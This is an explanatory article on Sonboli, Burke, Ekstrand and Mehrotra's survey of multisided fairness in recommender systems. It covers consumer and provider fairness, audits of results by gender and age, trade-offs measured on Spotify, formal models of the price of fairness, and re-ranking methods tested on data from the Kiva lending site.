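# "The Multisided Complexity of Fairness in Recommender Systems" by Sonboli, Burke, Ekstrand and Mehrotra

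## The article and the problem it addresses

A recommender system is software that picks and ranks items for a person, usually from records of past behaviour. Shops use these systems to suggest products, streaming services to choose the next song, and professional networks to show members job openings. Many of these services are multisided platforms, which bring together two or more kinds of participant. On a music platform, for example, the ranking that helps a listener find a song also affects which musicians get heard. Researchers who work on fairness in recommendation study how the benefits and harms of such rankings are distributed among the system's stakeholders, the people and organisations it affects.

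*The Multisided Complexity of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, by Sonboli, Burke and colleagues (2022), is a survey of research on fairness in recommender systems, published in *AI Magazine* (volume 43, issue 2, pages 164 to 176). In the abstract, they grant that recommender systems can show many of the same biases as other machine learning, but claim that personalisation, combined with the presence of several parties, makes the fairness question "manifest itself quite differently". Their examples are job listings, which involve applicants and employers, and music, which involves artists and listeners. The survey starts with the core ideas of algorithmic fairness and of multistakeholder recommendation, the study of systems that consider other parties as well as the person receiving the recommendations. It then covers techniques for measuring fairness, algorithms for improving it, and the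 feedback and popularity effects that can lead to unfair outcomes, and ends with directions for future research. The article's claims below come from its abstract alone, and the explanations come from the authors' other papers and from other researchers, who are named as they come up.

Records of the article differ on where two of its four authors worked. The journal's page lists Nasim Sonboli at Tufts University and Rishabh Mehrotra at the social media company ShareChat, while Drexel University's record lists Sonboli at the University of Colorado Boulder and Mehrotra at Spotify in London. Both list Robin Burke at Colorado Boulder and Michael Ekstrand at Boise State University. Job changes around the time of publication would explain the difference. In both records, three authors were academics and one worked in industry.

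All four had worked on parts of the problem before. Burke introduced the idea of multisided fairness in 2017. Sonboli's work concerns re-ranking, which means changing the order of a finished recommendation list to meet a further goal. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 framework of Sonboli's that uses social choice, the theory of combining many preferences into one decision, to arbitrate between several re-ranking methods. Ekstrand studied how recommenders treat book authors of different genders, and said on the podcast Recsperts that this subject was chosen partly because data was available. Mehrotra had studied whether some groups of users get worse results than others. *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (2022) cites this work alongside Ekstrand's. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues,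 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Mehrotra for the point that recommenders can promote diverse and equitable marketplaces.

### One job site and its parties

Suppose an accountant opens a job site. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2022), a monograph by Ekstrand, Das, Burke and colleagues, describes how such a site chooses which openings to show. The site already holds a representation of every opening, which includes its text, its metadata (employer, place and so on) and a record of who clicked on it or applied. It also holds a representation of the accountant, inferred from things like earlier clicks. It uses both to compute a score for each opening, an estimate of how useful it would be to the accountant, then sorts the openings by score and shows the top of the list. It logs what the accountant does next and uses the log in later rounds of scoring.

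Position matters a good deal because it affects an item's exposure, which is the attention the item can expect from its positions in recommendation lists. Suppose three job openings score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.60 for suitability, and the second place on the page draws half the attention of the first. The second employer's opening is almost as suitable as the first but gets half the exposure.

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, divides the stakeholders into three categories. Consumers, here the accountant, receive the recommendations. Providers, here the employers, supply or back the recommended items and gain when a consumer chooses one. The platform is the site itself, which built the recommender to match consumers with providers and profits in some way when a match succeeds. People can move between these roles. When a recruiter uses the same site to search for candidates,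 the recruiter becomes the consumer and the accountant is on the providers' side.

In Burke's example, the operator of a job site might want men and women with similar qualifications to see jobs of similar rank and salary. Collaborative filtering, the dominant technique, doesn't guarantee this, even though it works from users' behaviour and ignores their demographics. If men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs, the system can learn to show men more of them without storing anyone's gender.

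Burke's goal is a case of group fairness, which asks for comparable treatment or outcomes across groups. The simplest formal version is statistical parity. Let *a* stand for a person's group and *y* = 1 for the event that the system shows that person a given well-paid opening. Parity then requires

P(*y* = 1 | *a*) = P(*y* = 1),

so that knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their chance of seeing the job. If the site shows a finance director's post to 30 of every 100 male accountants, it must show it to 30 of every 100 female ones. US anti-discrimination law applies a looser test of the same form to hiring procedures, the four-fifths rule: where the dominant group passes at a rate of 30 in 100, a rate below 24 in 100 for the protected group counts as disparate impact. Ekstrand and colleagues stress that such a finding only opens the case. The defendant can reply that the practice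 serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less discriminatory practice would serve it too.

Individual fairness asks instead for similar treatment of similar individuals. It needs two distances: *d*, which measures how far two people differ in what matters for the task, and *D*, which measures how far apart the system's decisions about them are. With *M*(*i*) for the decision about person *i*, the requirement is

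if *d*(*i*, *j*) ≤ δ, then *D*(*M*(*i*), *M*(*j*)) ≤ ε.

Two accountants with nearly the same skills should see nearly the same jobs. The condition puts no limit on how the system treats people who differ, so whether it ensures fairness depends on the distance *d*. If *d* places two equally skilled candidates further apart because they differ in race, the system can show them different jobs and still satisfy the condition. The two kinds of fairness can also conflict with each other, as can other fairness measures.

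### Why a ranking is unlike a loan

Researchers developed most of these definitions of fairness for decisions such as loans, where a model estimates whether an applicant will repay and the bank approves or rejects the loan. Such definitions assume that the system makes and evaluates its decisions independently of one another, all at once, and by the same standard for everyone. Ekstrand and colleagues identify five ways in which recommendation differs from this setting.

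The most visible difference is that items compete for ranked positions. In the loan model, one applicant's success doesn't reduce another's chances, but only one job opening can be first in a list. Items can also compete indirectly, because some systems diversify their lists with a rule called maximal marginal relevance, under which each new item must add something that the items above it lack. If an accountancy post at one firm is ranked first, a near-identical post at another firm may lose second place to something quite different, even though it would be just as useful to the reader.

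Recommender systems also make decisions repeatedly, whereas the standard definitions assess fairness at a single moment. An opening that comes third today can come first tomorrow, for the same visitor or another. This eases the first problem, because two equally good openings that cannot share the top place in one list can take turns, and an evaluator can check whether exposure evens out over many lists. But repetition can also make an early advantage grow, because the system learns from reactions to what it has already shown. Researchers have been slow to study these effects, and Deldjoo and colleagues found only 16 works that considered an environment that changes over time.

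Personalisation also makes unfairness harder to identify. A recommendation should depend on the person receiving it, whereas a borrower's risk score should not depend on which loan officer sees it. A programmer and a herpetologist who both search for "python", for example, need different results. A difference between two people's lists is therefore weak evidence of unfairness on its own. Burke notes that some job seekers will accept lower pay for flexible hours or a shorter commute. An operator who wants the jobs recommended to men and women to have equal salaries therefore has to look beyond personal preference, identify salary as the outcome that matters, and control the algorithm with respect to it.

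The fourth departure concerns what counts as a correct decision. A bank eventually learns whether a loan was repaid, but whether a song or a job suits someone depends partly on that person's judgement. The same item may deserve a high score for one user and a low one for another. This is a problem for fairness definitions that compare error rates between groups, because calculating an error rate requires a record of the right answers.

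Finally, several parties in a recommender system have fairness claims. In lending, the bank wants a profit and the neighbourhood wants credit without foreclosures, but researchers who study fairness in lending focus on applicants and do not consider fairness to banks. On the job site, employers also have what people would recognise as a fairness claim. In Burke's example, the operator may need to ensure that the site recommends jobs at minority-owned businesses to the most desirable candidates at the same rate as jobs at white-owned ones.

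The comparison uses lending as the fairness literature models it, which is simpler than lending in practice. Applicants to a bank with limited capital compete for loans, and the bank learns about repayment only from the loans it has granted, a parallel with recommendation that Ekstrand and colleagues draw themselves. Some of the five differences therefore seem to be matters of degree. Personalisation and the number of claimants, which Sonboli and colleagues single out in their abstract, seem more fundamental.

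Burke's paper illustrates why the combination is harder than either part. Employers cannot go out and collect recommendations. They have to wait until a suitable candidate visits the site, which may happen rarely for a small firm with an unusual vacancy. An evaluator can therefore learn almost nothing from one accountant's list about whether the system treats that firm fairly. The evaluator has to look across everybody's lists, each of which ought to follow the taste of the person reading it.

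### A literature that mostly looks at one side

Burke presented the idea as a poster at a 2017 workshop on fairness in machine learning. Researchers on reciprocal recommendation, such as in online dating, already required that a match be acceptable to both people, and others had long studied popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than their relevance warrants. Burke added the fairness definitions used in classification and asked whether a given system owes fairness to its consumers, its providers, or both. He closes the paper by warning that suitable data would be hard to find, and results from one setting hard to apply to another, because what each party gains depends so much on the type of item and the platform's business model.

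Six years later, that warning looked sound. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 150 computer-science papers on fair recommendation and found that the large majority considered only one side, which they call an important research gap. More than a third of the papers used one of the MovieLens collections of film ratings, some of which contain no sensitive attributes. Only a few dealt with job recommendation, where discrimination is a current public issue. Among the 83 technical papers whose methods they classified, six involved human participants and three reported field tests. They came across only one paper based on interviews, one of Sonboli's. This leaves very little evidence about what people on either side of a platform consider fair.

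More recent accounts suggest that research is slowly shifting toward fairness for several sides. According to *FairSort* (2024), most research still secured fairness for one side, and only a few studies had addressed several. Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis write in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* that early work concentrated on consumers and that recent studies increasingly recognise effects on several stakeholders at once.

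The newest figures cover only recommenders built on large language models. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies studies of these systems by whose fairness they examine. When each study is counted once, 22 examine fairness for users, 13 for items or their providers, and 10 for both sides, so a little over a fifth are two-sided. A study counted as two-sided only if it evaluated or optimised both sides jointly, and discussing the second side was not enough. This share can't be compared with the earlier survey's to show a trend, because the two surveys cover different systems. Ma and colleagues also caution against reading the thinly studied areas as unimportant. They attribute the gaps to what researchers can currently measure, because data on providers' protected attributes are rarely available and what counts as a benefit to a provider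 varies by domain.

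## Fairness to consumers and fairness to providers

Burke sorts recommender systems into three classes by which side has a claim to fairness. C-fairness, or consumer-side fairness, applies where the operator must consider whether recommendations disadvantage a protected class of recipients. P-fairness, or provider-side fairness, applies where the people who supply the items need protection. CP-fairness applies where both sides have a claim.

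Burke's example of C-fairness is a credit card company that recommends card offers. All the cards come from one bank, so there are no competing providers to protect. Credit cards have a rough objective order, since low interest, low fees and a high limit are better, other things equal. An auditor can therefore check whether women see more expensive cards than men in the same financial position. Click rates wouldn't be enough to tell, because people can click only on what the system shows them. A woman who accepts a card at 25% interest might have preferred the 15% card shown to a man. If a comparison site recommended cards from ten banks, fairness to providers would matter too, because a small bank could reasonably complain that its offers never appeared.

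Burke's example of P-fairness is Kiva, a site whose members, largely in the United States, fund interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs around the world. Local partner organisations make the loans and post the requests. Kiva had no personalised recommender in 2017, but Burke supposes that if it built one, it would want capital to reach its partners fairly despite known biases in whom members choose to fund. Burke sees no fairness question on the members' side, because they are in effect donors and get no direct benefit. This seems to dismiss the question a little too quickly, since a member who wants to support farmers but only ever sees shopkeepers is poorly served, even if the stakes are low. Fairness among the partners also doesn't guarantee that the entrepreneurs they lend to are treated fairly.

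The duty to providers can come from business needs as well as from law. Burke's other example is Etsy, an online craft marketplace that needs new sellers and so might want them to get a reasonable share of recommendations.

Rental housing is an example of the CP case. A site may have to show minority applicants properties similar to those it shows white applicants, and also refer well-qualified tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones. Meeting the first requirement doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose 100 white and 100 minority renters use the site, and half of each group have strong credit histories. The site shows white landlords' flats to everyone with strong credit and minority landlords' flats to everyone else. Both groups of renters see the same mix of listings, yet no minority landlord hears from a tenant with strong credit. A site could also send equally good tenants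 to all landlords while showing minority renters smaller flats. Burke suggests first making the ranking fair to consumers and then passing it to a mechanism that protects providers, but leaves open how the combination would affect each party.

These classes describe products, and one company can run products of different classes. On the job site, the accountant can object to poor listings as a consumer and to appearing on page nine as a candidate in the recruiters' search.

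### Who competes with whom

That change of role also changes the accountant's competition. In the candidate search, the accountant competes with other candidates for the top places on a recruiter's list. Economists call those places a rivalrous, or subtractable, good because a candidate who takes one leaves fewer for the others. But if the site gets better at finding suitable job listings for a nurse, the accountant's own list of jobs is usually no worse.

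Ekstrand and colleagues conclude from this asymmetry that the two kinds of unfairness call for different corrections. Correcting unequal treatment of providers within a given list means moving someone down. An engineer could close a gap between consumers by making the better results worse, but the well-served users' good results are not usually the reason the others' are bad. The researchers call this approach "itself arguably unfair". They give the example of a new user, who gets worse recommendations than an established user with a long history because the system knows little about the new user. Nobody would think it a good solution to corrupt the established user's list until the two were equal.

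*Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* makes the same argument, treating the gap as a symptom of the actual problem, which is that some people get bad recommendations. Training a model to minimise the gap can make users compete when they didn't before, and the paper cites one such method that significantly reduced the majority group's utility. It argues for addressing the cause instead. For example, if a music service does badly in one region because its data about local songs are poor, the company can pay for better data.

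Helping an under-served group can sometimes disadvantage the majority. Ekstrand and colleagues list one possible cause of a gap as a single model of relevance that fits the majority but is applied to everyone. Refitting that model to serve both groups might make the majority's results somewhat worse. Engineers' time is also limited, so work on the under-served group's queries leaves less time for everyone else's. Still, neither point supports making anyone's results worse just to narrow the gap.

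### When the items run out

The asymmetry weakens when items are scarce. Shafiloo and colleagues list event tickets, hotel rooms, medical appointments, course seats and limited-edition products as examples. Recommending these items partly allocates them, because a seat that goes to one person is unavailable to others.

Suppose a site has 40 concert tickets left and recommends them first to the 40 users whose tastes it knows best. Less active users who would have loved the concert miss it because the site served the others so well. Moving ten of those recommendations to less active users leaves some well-served users worse off, but lets ten other people go. Making an active listener's playlist worse helps no one. The argument against lowering good results therefore applies when no one benefits from the loss, but not to tickets.

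Jobs fall somewhere in between. As Ekstrand and colleagues note, showing an item to one person doesn't in itself make it unavailable to others; that happens only when someone gets it. But if 50 equally qualified people apply for one post and the site then brings in 50 more, each applicant's chance drops from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. A site that wants to treat job seekers fairly has to consider both how widely it advertises each post and how well its recommendations suit each person.

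Shafiloo and colleagues describe two recent responses. One, from 2024, compensates consumers over several sessions when they miss an item they wanted. The other is EQUALI, a framework that Shafiloo and co-authors published in 2026. It considers providers as well as consumers, and takes account of earlier interactions and allocations when it distributes scarce items. Both approaches consider fairness over time, since someone has to miss out today but the same person need not keep missing out. This seems better suited to recommending concerts than jobs, because a specialist who loses the one suitable vacancy may wait a long time for another.

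### Do some users get worse results?

Researchers usually check whether a system serves some groups of consumers worse than others by averaging a standard quality measure separately for each group. An overall average can hide these differences. If 90 users get results that score 0.8 and 10 get results that score 0.3, the overall average is 0.75. If those 10 users leave, the average rises to 0.8, even though nobody's results have improved.

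An early large study of this kind looked at web search, which, like recommendation, ranks items for a person. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) examined two weeks of US searches on Microsoft's Bing from February 2016. The data covered 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people whose age and gender were on record. They measured satisfaction in four ways, including how often people rephrased a query and how many results they clicked on and stayed with for more than 30 seconds. Men and women scored about the same, but older users scored better than younger ones on all four measures.

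But older and younger people search for different things, so the researchers compared only searches with the same query, results page and final choice of result, which left 1.2 million page views. The differences between age groups shrank considerably. Two further methods, which kept more of the data, showed a slight advantage for older users. Mehrotra and colleagues doubted that even this reflected greater satisfaction, partly because they saw the same trend in data from a competing search engine. If older people read more slowly, more of their clicks will pass the 30-second mark whether or not the page was useful.

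The strict comparison is also limited because it kept under 4% of the page views, mostly from easy and popular queries. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that a real disadvantage could exist in the searches that such matching discards.

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, asked the same question about film and music recommendations. They trained standard algorithms on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm, then scored each user's list by how near the top it placed items the user had liked or played. They found statistically significant differences between men and women, and in some cases between age groups, though not always in the same direction. The amount of data the system held on each person didn't explain the differences, but the make-up of the training data explained more. When the researchers resampled it to represent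 men and women equally, the gender gap shrank substantially. Deleting data about the larger group is a doubtful fix for a working system, but doing so in an experiment helps to find the cause of the gap.

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) repeated the work in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* and found that results were worse for women than for men and got worse with age. Users from countries with more people in the data got better results. Both how much people used the service and how popular their tastes were strongly predicted the quality of their results. This is compatible with the earlier finding about the amount of data, since a long history may help everyone and still leave a gap between men and women with equally long histories. The age trend is harder to reconcile with the one on Bing, where results improved with age. Gaps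 between groups are evidently common, but the direction of a gap on one service does not reliably predict its direction on another.

### Who gets recommended?

The two best-known studies of gender on the provider side concern books and music. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, combined six public data sets to link readers' ratings to library records of authors' gender. They found that women had written a larger share of the books that readers rated than of the books in the Library of Congress catalogue. On GoodReads, a social network for readers, the split between men and women was close to even. Ekstrand and Kluver then trained common recommendation algorithms on the ratings. Several of the algorithms recommended more books by women to people who had rated more books by women, though the strength of this effect varied with the algorithm.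 Re-ranking the lists to balance men and women equally reduced accuracy only slightly.

Whether any of this is unfair depends on the baseline. If women's share of a recommendation list fell between their shares of the library catalogue and of GoodReads, the list would over-represent them against the catalogue and under-represent them against GoodReads. Ekstrand and Kluver instead compare each list with its reader's own history, but a list that matches this history may still disadvantage a female novelist whose likely readers have mostly read men. They make no claim about which distribution is right, and say that they lack the data to tell over-representation from under-representation. The library records also handle transgender and non-binary authors badly.

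Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), two of whom worked at Spotify, used the company's own data in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*. In 30 days of streams from April 2020, women and mixed-gender groups together accounted for 21.75% of the streams that listeners chose themselves and 23.55% of those that came from recommendations. Genre made far more difference than the source of the stream. Male-only acts received 95% of rap and hip hop streams, while around 40% of pop performers were women or groups with at least one woman.

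In a second analysis, of 200,000 paying US users over 28 days in 2018, listeners who heard more women in recommended playlists also chose more women themselves. This correlation doesn't show that recommendations change habits, because a system that learns from people's choices would produce the same pattern. The researchers also had professional curators label 1,330 artists at six levels of popularity. Women, non-binary artists and mixed groups were more common among beginners than in the middle tiers, and solo women were more common again among the superstars. A shortage of female beginners therefore doesn't fully explain the gender imbalance, some of which arises later in artists' careers.

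The small advantage for women in Spotify's recommendations doesn't show that recommendation algorithms favour them. Bauer and Ferraro reported in The Conversation in 2021 that a widely used algorithm was more likely to pick music by men. Spotify's figure covers playlists by human editors as well as by algorithms. It counts only tracks played for at least 30 seconds, so it measures what listeners accepted, which may differ from what the service offered them.

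### Why diversity is not enough

Counting the women artists in a list of songs resembles measuring the list's diversity, and the techniques overlap, but the purposes differ. Designers usually diversify a list for the consumer, to cover several things the person might want, while provider-side fairness is meant to give the people who made the items a fair chance to be found. Ekstrand and colleagues accept that a method built for diversity can improve fairness, but they want to judge the result with a fairness measure.

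Burke shows how the two can come apart. A music service could add the same three women to every list of ten songs. Every list would then be 30% female, and every other woman on the service would get nothing. To spread recommendations across all providers, Burke proposes an auction. Each provider receives a budget of artificial currency and bids for the chance to appear when a suitable consumer arrives. If *B* is the total budget, *p* the number of providers in the protected group and *q* the number outside it, each protected provider gets

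*B* / 2*p*,

and each of the others gets

*B* / 2*q*.

If 1,000 credits are split equally between a group of 10 protected providers and a group of 90 others, each protected provider gets 50 credits and each of the others gets about 5.6. Burke offers this as a way to achieve fairness to individual providers, and it does give each protected provider its own budget, but only the group totals are equal. An operator would need a reason beyond wanting varied lists to give each protected provider nine times as many credits as each of the others.

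### More than two sides

Considering only consumers and providers leaves out some of the people with the most at stake, who neither receive recommendations nor supply the items. Ekstrand and colleagues discuss information subjects, the people an item is about. For example, image searches for "CEO" have returned too many white men, and the women missing from the results are not the photographers who supplied the pictures. Taking turns can work for providers but works less well for subjects, because a user who sees only men still gets a false impression even if the next user sees a mixture.

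Food delivery platforms such as Uber Eats add another party, the drivers. They take no part when the platform recommends restaurants to diners, but the recommendations affect how many orders they get, how difficult their trips are and how much they are tipped. Navigation apps that send traffic down side streets also affect the people who live there. Ekstrand and colleagues cite a search engine that displayed a row of "Famous Cherokee Indians", most of whom had no documented Cherokee ancestry. This did little harm to the celebrities shown. The Cherokee nation had the stronger complaint, although it was not a consumer, a provider or even, strictly, a subject of the items.

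Shafiloo and colleagues also count platforms and individual items as stakeholders. Platforms were already the third category in Burke's scheme, but a platform's interest in revenue is not obviously a claim to fairness, particularly when the platform controls the ranking. An item such as a song has no interests of its own, but items are worth considering separately because a provider can receive plenty of exposure while a few hits from its catalogue get all of it. If the provider is a record label, its other artists lose out.

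The objection is right that people other than consumers and providers can be harmed, and an operator who checked only those two groups would miss the drivers. But the distinction between the two groups still largely holds, because providers compete for places and consumers mostly don't. Drivers are much like providers in this respect, since they compete for a limited number of orders.

A harder problem is that a single item can have several providers. A recorded song may involve a lead artist, session musicians, songwriters, a producer and a label, and what is fair to one may not be fair to another. Ekstrand and colleagues found little data on how these groups view fairness, apart from a set of interviews with musicians. The Spotify study considered only the main performer's gender, so a song written by a woman and recorded by a man was counted as male.

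## When fairness to one side costs the other

When a platform moves exposure from one provider to another, the effect on consumers depends on how relevant the competing items are to them. If a listener would enjoy two songs equally, the service can swap them without making the listener worse off. If the listener has an 80% chance of enjoying one song and a 50% chance of enjoying the other, putting the 50% song first lowers the listener's utility (a stakeholder's estimated benefit from the recommendations). A service that guarantees exposure to every artist will have to make some swaps that lower listeners' utility, unless each artist already has enough listeners who like that artist best.

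### What did it cost on Spotify?

Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, estimated this cost for music streaming. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey that describes the study in detail, the data came from Spotify and covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. The researchers scored each playlist's relevance to a listener and, separately, its fairness to artists. For the fairness score they sorted artists by popularity into bins of equal size, ten of them according to *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020). If a playlist *s* has *n*₁ artists from the first bin, *n*₂ from the next and so on, its score is

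*ψ*(*s*) = √*n*₁ + √*n*₂ + … + √*n*₁₀.

The square roots reward variety. Ten artists from a single bin score about 3.2, while one artist from each bin scores 10.

Very few playlists scored well on both relevance and fairness, so the researchers compared several rules for choosing which to recommend. One rule used a weighted average of the two scores, and another picked the fairest playlist that met a minimum relevance. Adaptive rules put more weight on fairness for listeners who had responded well to fair playlists before.

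The researchers estimated satisfaction from logs, without trying each rule on live listeners. They kept the cases in which a new rule would have made the same choice as the old system, and gave extra weight to choices the old system rarely made, so a playlist it chose one time in ten counted ten times. Mehrotra and Carterette (2020), in *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4*, give results for five rules and use "diversity" to mean the spread across artists.

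| Rule for choosing playlists | Loss in artist diversity | Loss in relevance | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diversity only | 0% | 57.7% | −32.2% |
| Weighted average, 70% relevance | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Minimum relevance of 0.7 | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Adapted to each listener | 15.0% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

Ignoring relevance cut satisfaction by about a third (35%, according to the survey), but satisfaction did not drop significantly until the weight on fairness passed 20%. In the last two rows, relevance fell and satisfaction rose. The relevance score evidently did not capture something that listeners valued, so lower relevance does not reliably mean lower satisfaction. The adaptive rule probably did well because it gave variety to listeners who liked it and not to those who wanted one particular artist.

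The fairness score is rather narrow, though. It doesn't account for how popular the artists in each bin are, and an artist who appears on none of the 5,000 playlists gains nothing from any of these rules.

### When is fairness free?

The Spotify results don't explain why fairness should cost more in some places than in others. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, offer a mathematical model that helps to explain it. The platform recommends one item to each user, choosing item *j* for user *i* with probability *ρ*ᵢⱼ. If it does so, the user and the item both gain utility *w*ᵢⱼ. The model then compares everyone's expected utility with the best the platform could do for them alone. For a user, the best is to get their favourite item every time:

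*U*ᵢ = (Σⱼ *ρ*ᵢⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ) / maxⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ.

For an item, the best is to reach every user:

*I*ⱼ = (Σᵢ *ρ*ᵢⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ.

Fairness to users is the lowest score of any user, and fairness to items is the lowest score of any item. With no guarantee to items, every user gets their favourite and scores 1. Under maximal item fairness, the platform makes the lowest item score as high as possible, and only then does what it can for the worst-off user. The price of fairness is the share of the worst-off user's score that this takes away:

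price = (*U*ₘᵢₙ without the guarantee − *U*ₘᵢₙ with it) / *U*ₘᵢₙ without it.

Suppose every listener gets 0.9 from one song and 0.1 from another. Because all listeners value the songs identically, each song's score equals its share of the recommendations, and an equal split makes the lower score as high as possible. Each listener then expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, about 56% of the 0.9 they could have had, so the price of fairness is about 0.44.

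If half the listeners instead have the opposite taste, the platform can give everyone their favourite, and each song gets 90% of what it would gain from reaching everybody. No other arrangement would raise the lower item score, so the price is zero. If three-quarters of listeners prefer the first song and the rest prefer the second, the price is about 0.16.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of items when users form two groups with exactly opposite preferences: the closer the groups are in size, the less one side loses from fairness to the other. They suggest that a platform should apply a fairness guarantee across all its users, because applying it separately within groups of similar users would lose the benefit of diverse tastes.

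Maximal item fairness is very demanding when all listeners prefer the same song. It gives half the recommendations to a song that nobody much likes, because the model measures each song's exposure only against that song's own best case. If the platform sets the guarantee at half its maximum, it needs to recommend the weaker song only a quarter of the time, and listeners get about 78% of their best possible utility.

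### Users the system barely knows

In the model, a guarantee to providers can also harm new users. A platform with no data on someone might assume that they have average tastes. Suppose half of its known listeners value three songs at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other half value them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. Recommending the middle song lowers a known listener's score from 1 to 0.33, but seems to lower a new listener's only to 0.6. To meet the guarantee, the platform therefore recommends the middle song to new listeners, although each of them has one of the two known tastes and loses just as much as a known listener would.

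Greenwood and colleagues show that, when items have no fairness guarantee, the worst-off user need not lose more than half of the achievable score because of bad estimates. With maximal item fairness, that user can lose almost all of it. Designing the system to protect the worst-off user doesn't solve the problem, because it uses the same bad estimates to identify that user.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers built a prototype recommender for arXiv, an online repository of scientific preprints. They inferred the interests of 20,512 computer science authors from papers posted before 2020, and scored how well 14,307 papers from 2020 matched them. In samples of 500 authors and 200 papers, guaranteeing items up to 90% of the best achievable minimum made recommendations only a little worse for users on average. Beyond that, users' losses rose steeply. Losses were also larger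 among users with similar interests, consistent with the theory.

When the researchers hid the data on 10% of the authors, those authors got poor recommendations. The loss caused by the missing data was already very high without the guarantee, and adding the guarantee did not increase it on average. The possible harm described by the theorem therefore didn't appear in this test. The test relies on similarity between texts, which only weakly predicts what the authors later cited.

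### Longer lists

Most services recommend several items at once. In *Equity by Design*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested whether such services can still be fair to providers without making recommendations worse for users, using film ratings from MovieLens, Amazon reviews and simulated data. They guaranteed each provider a minimum number of appearances across all users' lists. With one recommendation per user, the guarantee barely lowered user utility. With ten, the strictest guarantee lowered average user utility by 15 to 25%. The researchers attribute this to two things: places further down the list already go to items the user likes less, and the losses from moving exposure add up over all ten places.

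The comparison is less informative for the film data, which has 943 users and 1,680 films. If each user gets one recommendation, many films can't appear at all, so the most the platform can guarantee every film is zero appearances, which takes nothing away from users. With ten recommendations per user, it can guarantee every film five appearances. The Amazon data has as many users as items, so the increase in users' losses there is better evidence.

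Less strict guarantees, at about 30 to 60% of the maximum, increased the share of stock sold in simulations because popular items sold out less quickly. The total value of sales also rose, but this means less because the researchers had assigned higher values to less popular items. Maximising average utility, or the utility of the worst-off individual, left some groups of users with 20 to 40% lower relevance than others. Focusing on the worst-served groups narrowed these gaps without much loss elsewhere. These results come from offline simulations that assume every place in a list gets equal attention.

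In *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) also report that a platform can maintain revenue while meeting chosen levels of fairness to both users and sellers. Their method learns users' preferences as it makes recommendations.

### Where engineers can intervene

An engineer can try to make a recommender fairer before, during or after training. Before training, the engineer can resample the data or add "antidote data", extra records that offset a bias. This addresses the problem early but doesn't guarantee that the final recommendation lists will be fair.

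During training, the engineer can change what the model optimises. *Fairness in Ranking* describes a method by Kamishima and colleagues that rewards a model for making its predicted ratings independent of a chosen attribute, such as a film's age or a user's gender. In simplified form, the model minimises

prediction error − *η* × independence,

where a larger *η* puts more weight on independence. In tests on films and sushi, the method achieved independence at a small cost in accuracy.

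Re-ranking happens after training, works with any recommender, and can guarantee a group a share of the visible places. In the United States, it may face legal objections because it intervenes at the point of decision. LinkedIn used it in its search tool for recruiters to match the gender balance near the top of each list to the balance among relevant candidates. In a live comparison, the lists became more representative with no fall in the performance measures, and LinkedIn kept the change.

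Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, use a method that builds a new list one item at a time. At each step it scores every remaining item as

predicted interest + *λ* × *τ* × provider bonus,

and adds the item with the highest score. An item gets the bonus only if its provider isn't yet on the list. The engineer sets *λ*, the general weight on fairness, while *τ* reflects how widely the user has spread past choices among providers.

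Suppose each region of the world counts as a provider on the lending site Kiva, and the whole bonus term comes to 0.10 for a particular member. The member's predicted interest is 0.50 and 0.48 in two African loans and 0.42 in a South American one. In the first round all three loans get the bonus, and the 0.50 loan wins with 0.60. In the second round Africa is already on the list, so the other African loan stays at 0.48, while the South American loan scores 0.52 and takes second place. If the member had only ever lent in Africa, *τ* would be zero and the order would not change.

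In a test on Kiva's data, re-ranking increased the average number of regions on a recommendation list from fewer than three to more than five, out of eight, and reduced accuracy by 5%. The original algorithm had made 69% of its recommendations in Asia and Africa and 0.2% in Oceania. Covering more regions is a modest goal, however, because one loan from Oceania on a list counts as much as five, and a listed loan may still not get funded.

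### Who bears the cost?

Personalising the bonus also determines which users give something up. Members who have lent in many regions have their lists re-ranked the most, while those who stick to one region keep theirs. This seems sensible if flexible users lose less, but the same people then lose out every time. Farastu and colleagues, as summarised by Greenwood and colleagues, add that this gives users a reason to appear pickier than they are.

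The variety in a user's past choices may also be a poor measure of their flexibility. Mehrotra and Carterette report that the diversity of Spotify users' listening did not predict whether they would stay engaged when recommendations departed from their usual taste. A model that used other information predicted this with 70% accuracy. A system that relied on past variety could therefore give the least suitable lists to people who dislike them as much as other users do.

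### How popularity feeds on itself

The calculations above treat relevance as fixed, but a recommender estimates relevance partly from reactions to its earlier recommendations. Suppose two songs are equally good, and one in ten listeners saves each. If the service plays the first song to 900 people and the second to 100, it records 90 saves for the first and 10 for the second. A system that counts saves will then promote the first song even more. Dividing saves by plays would avoid this mistake, but the estimate for the second song would still rest on much less data.

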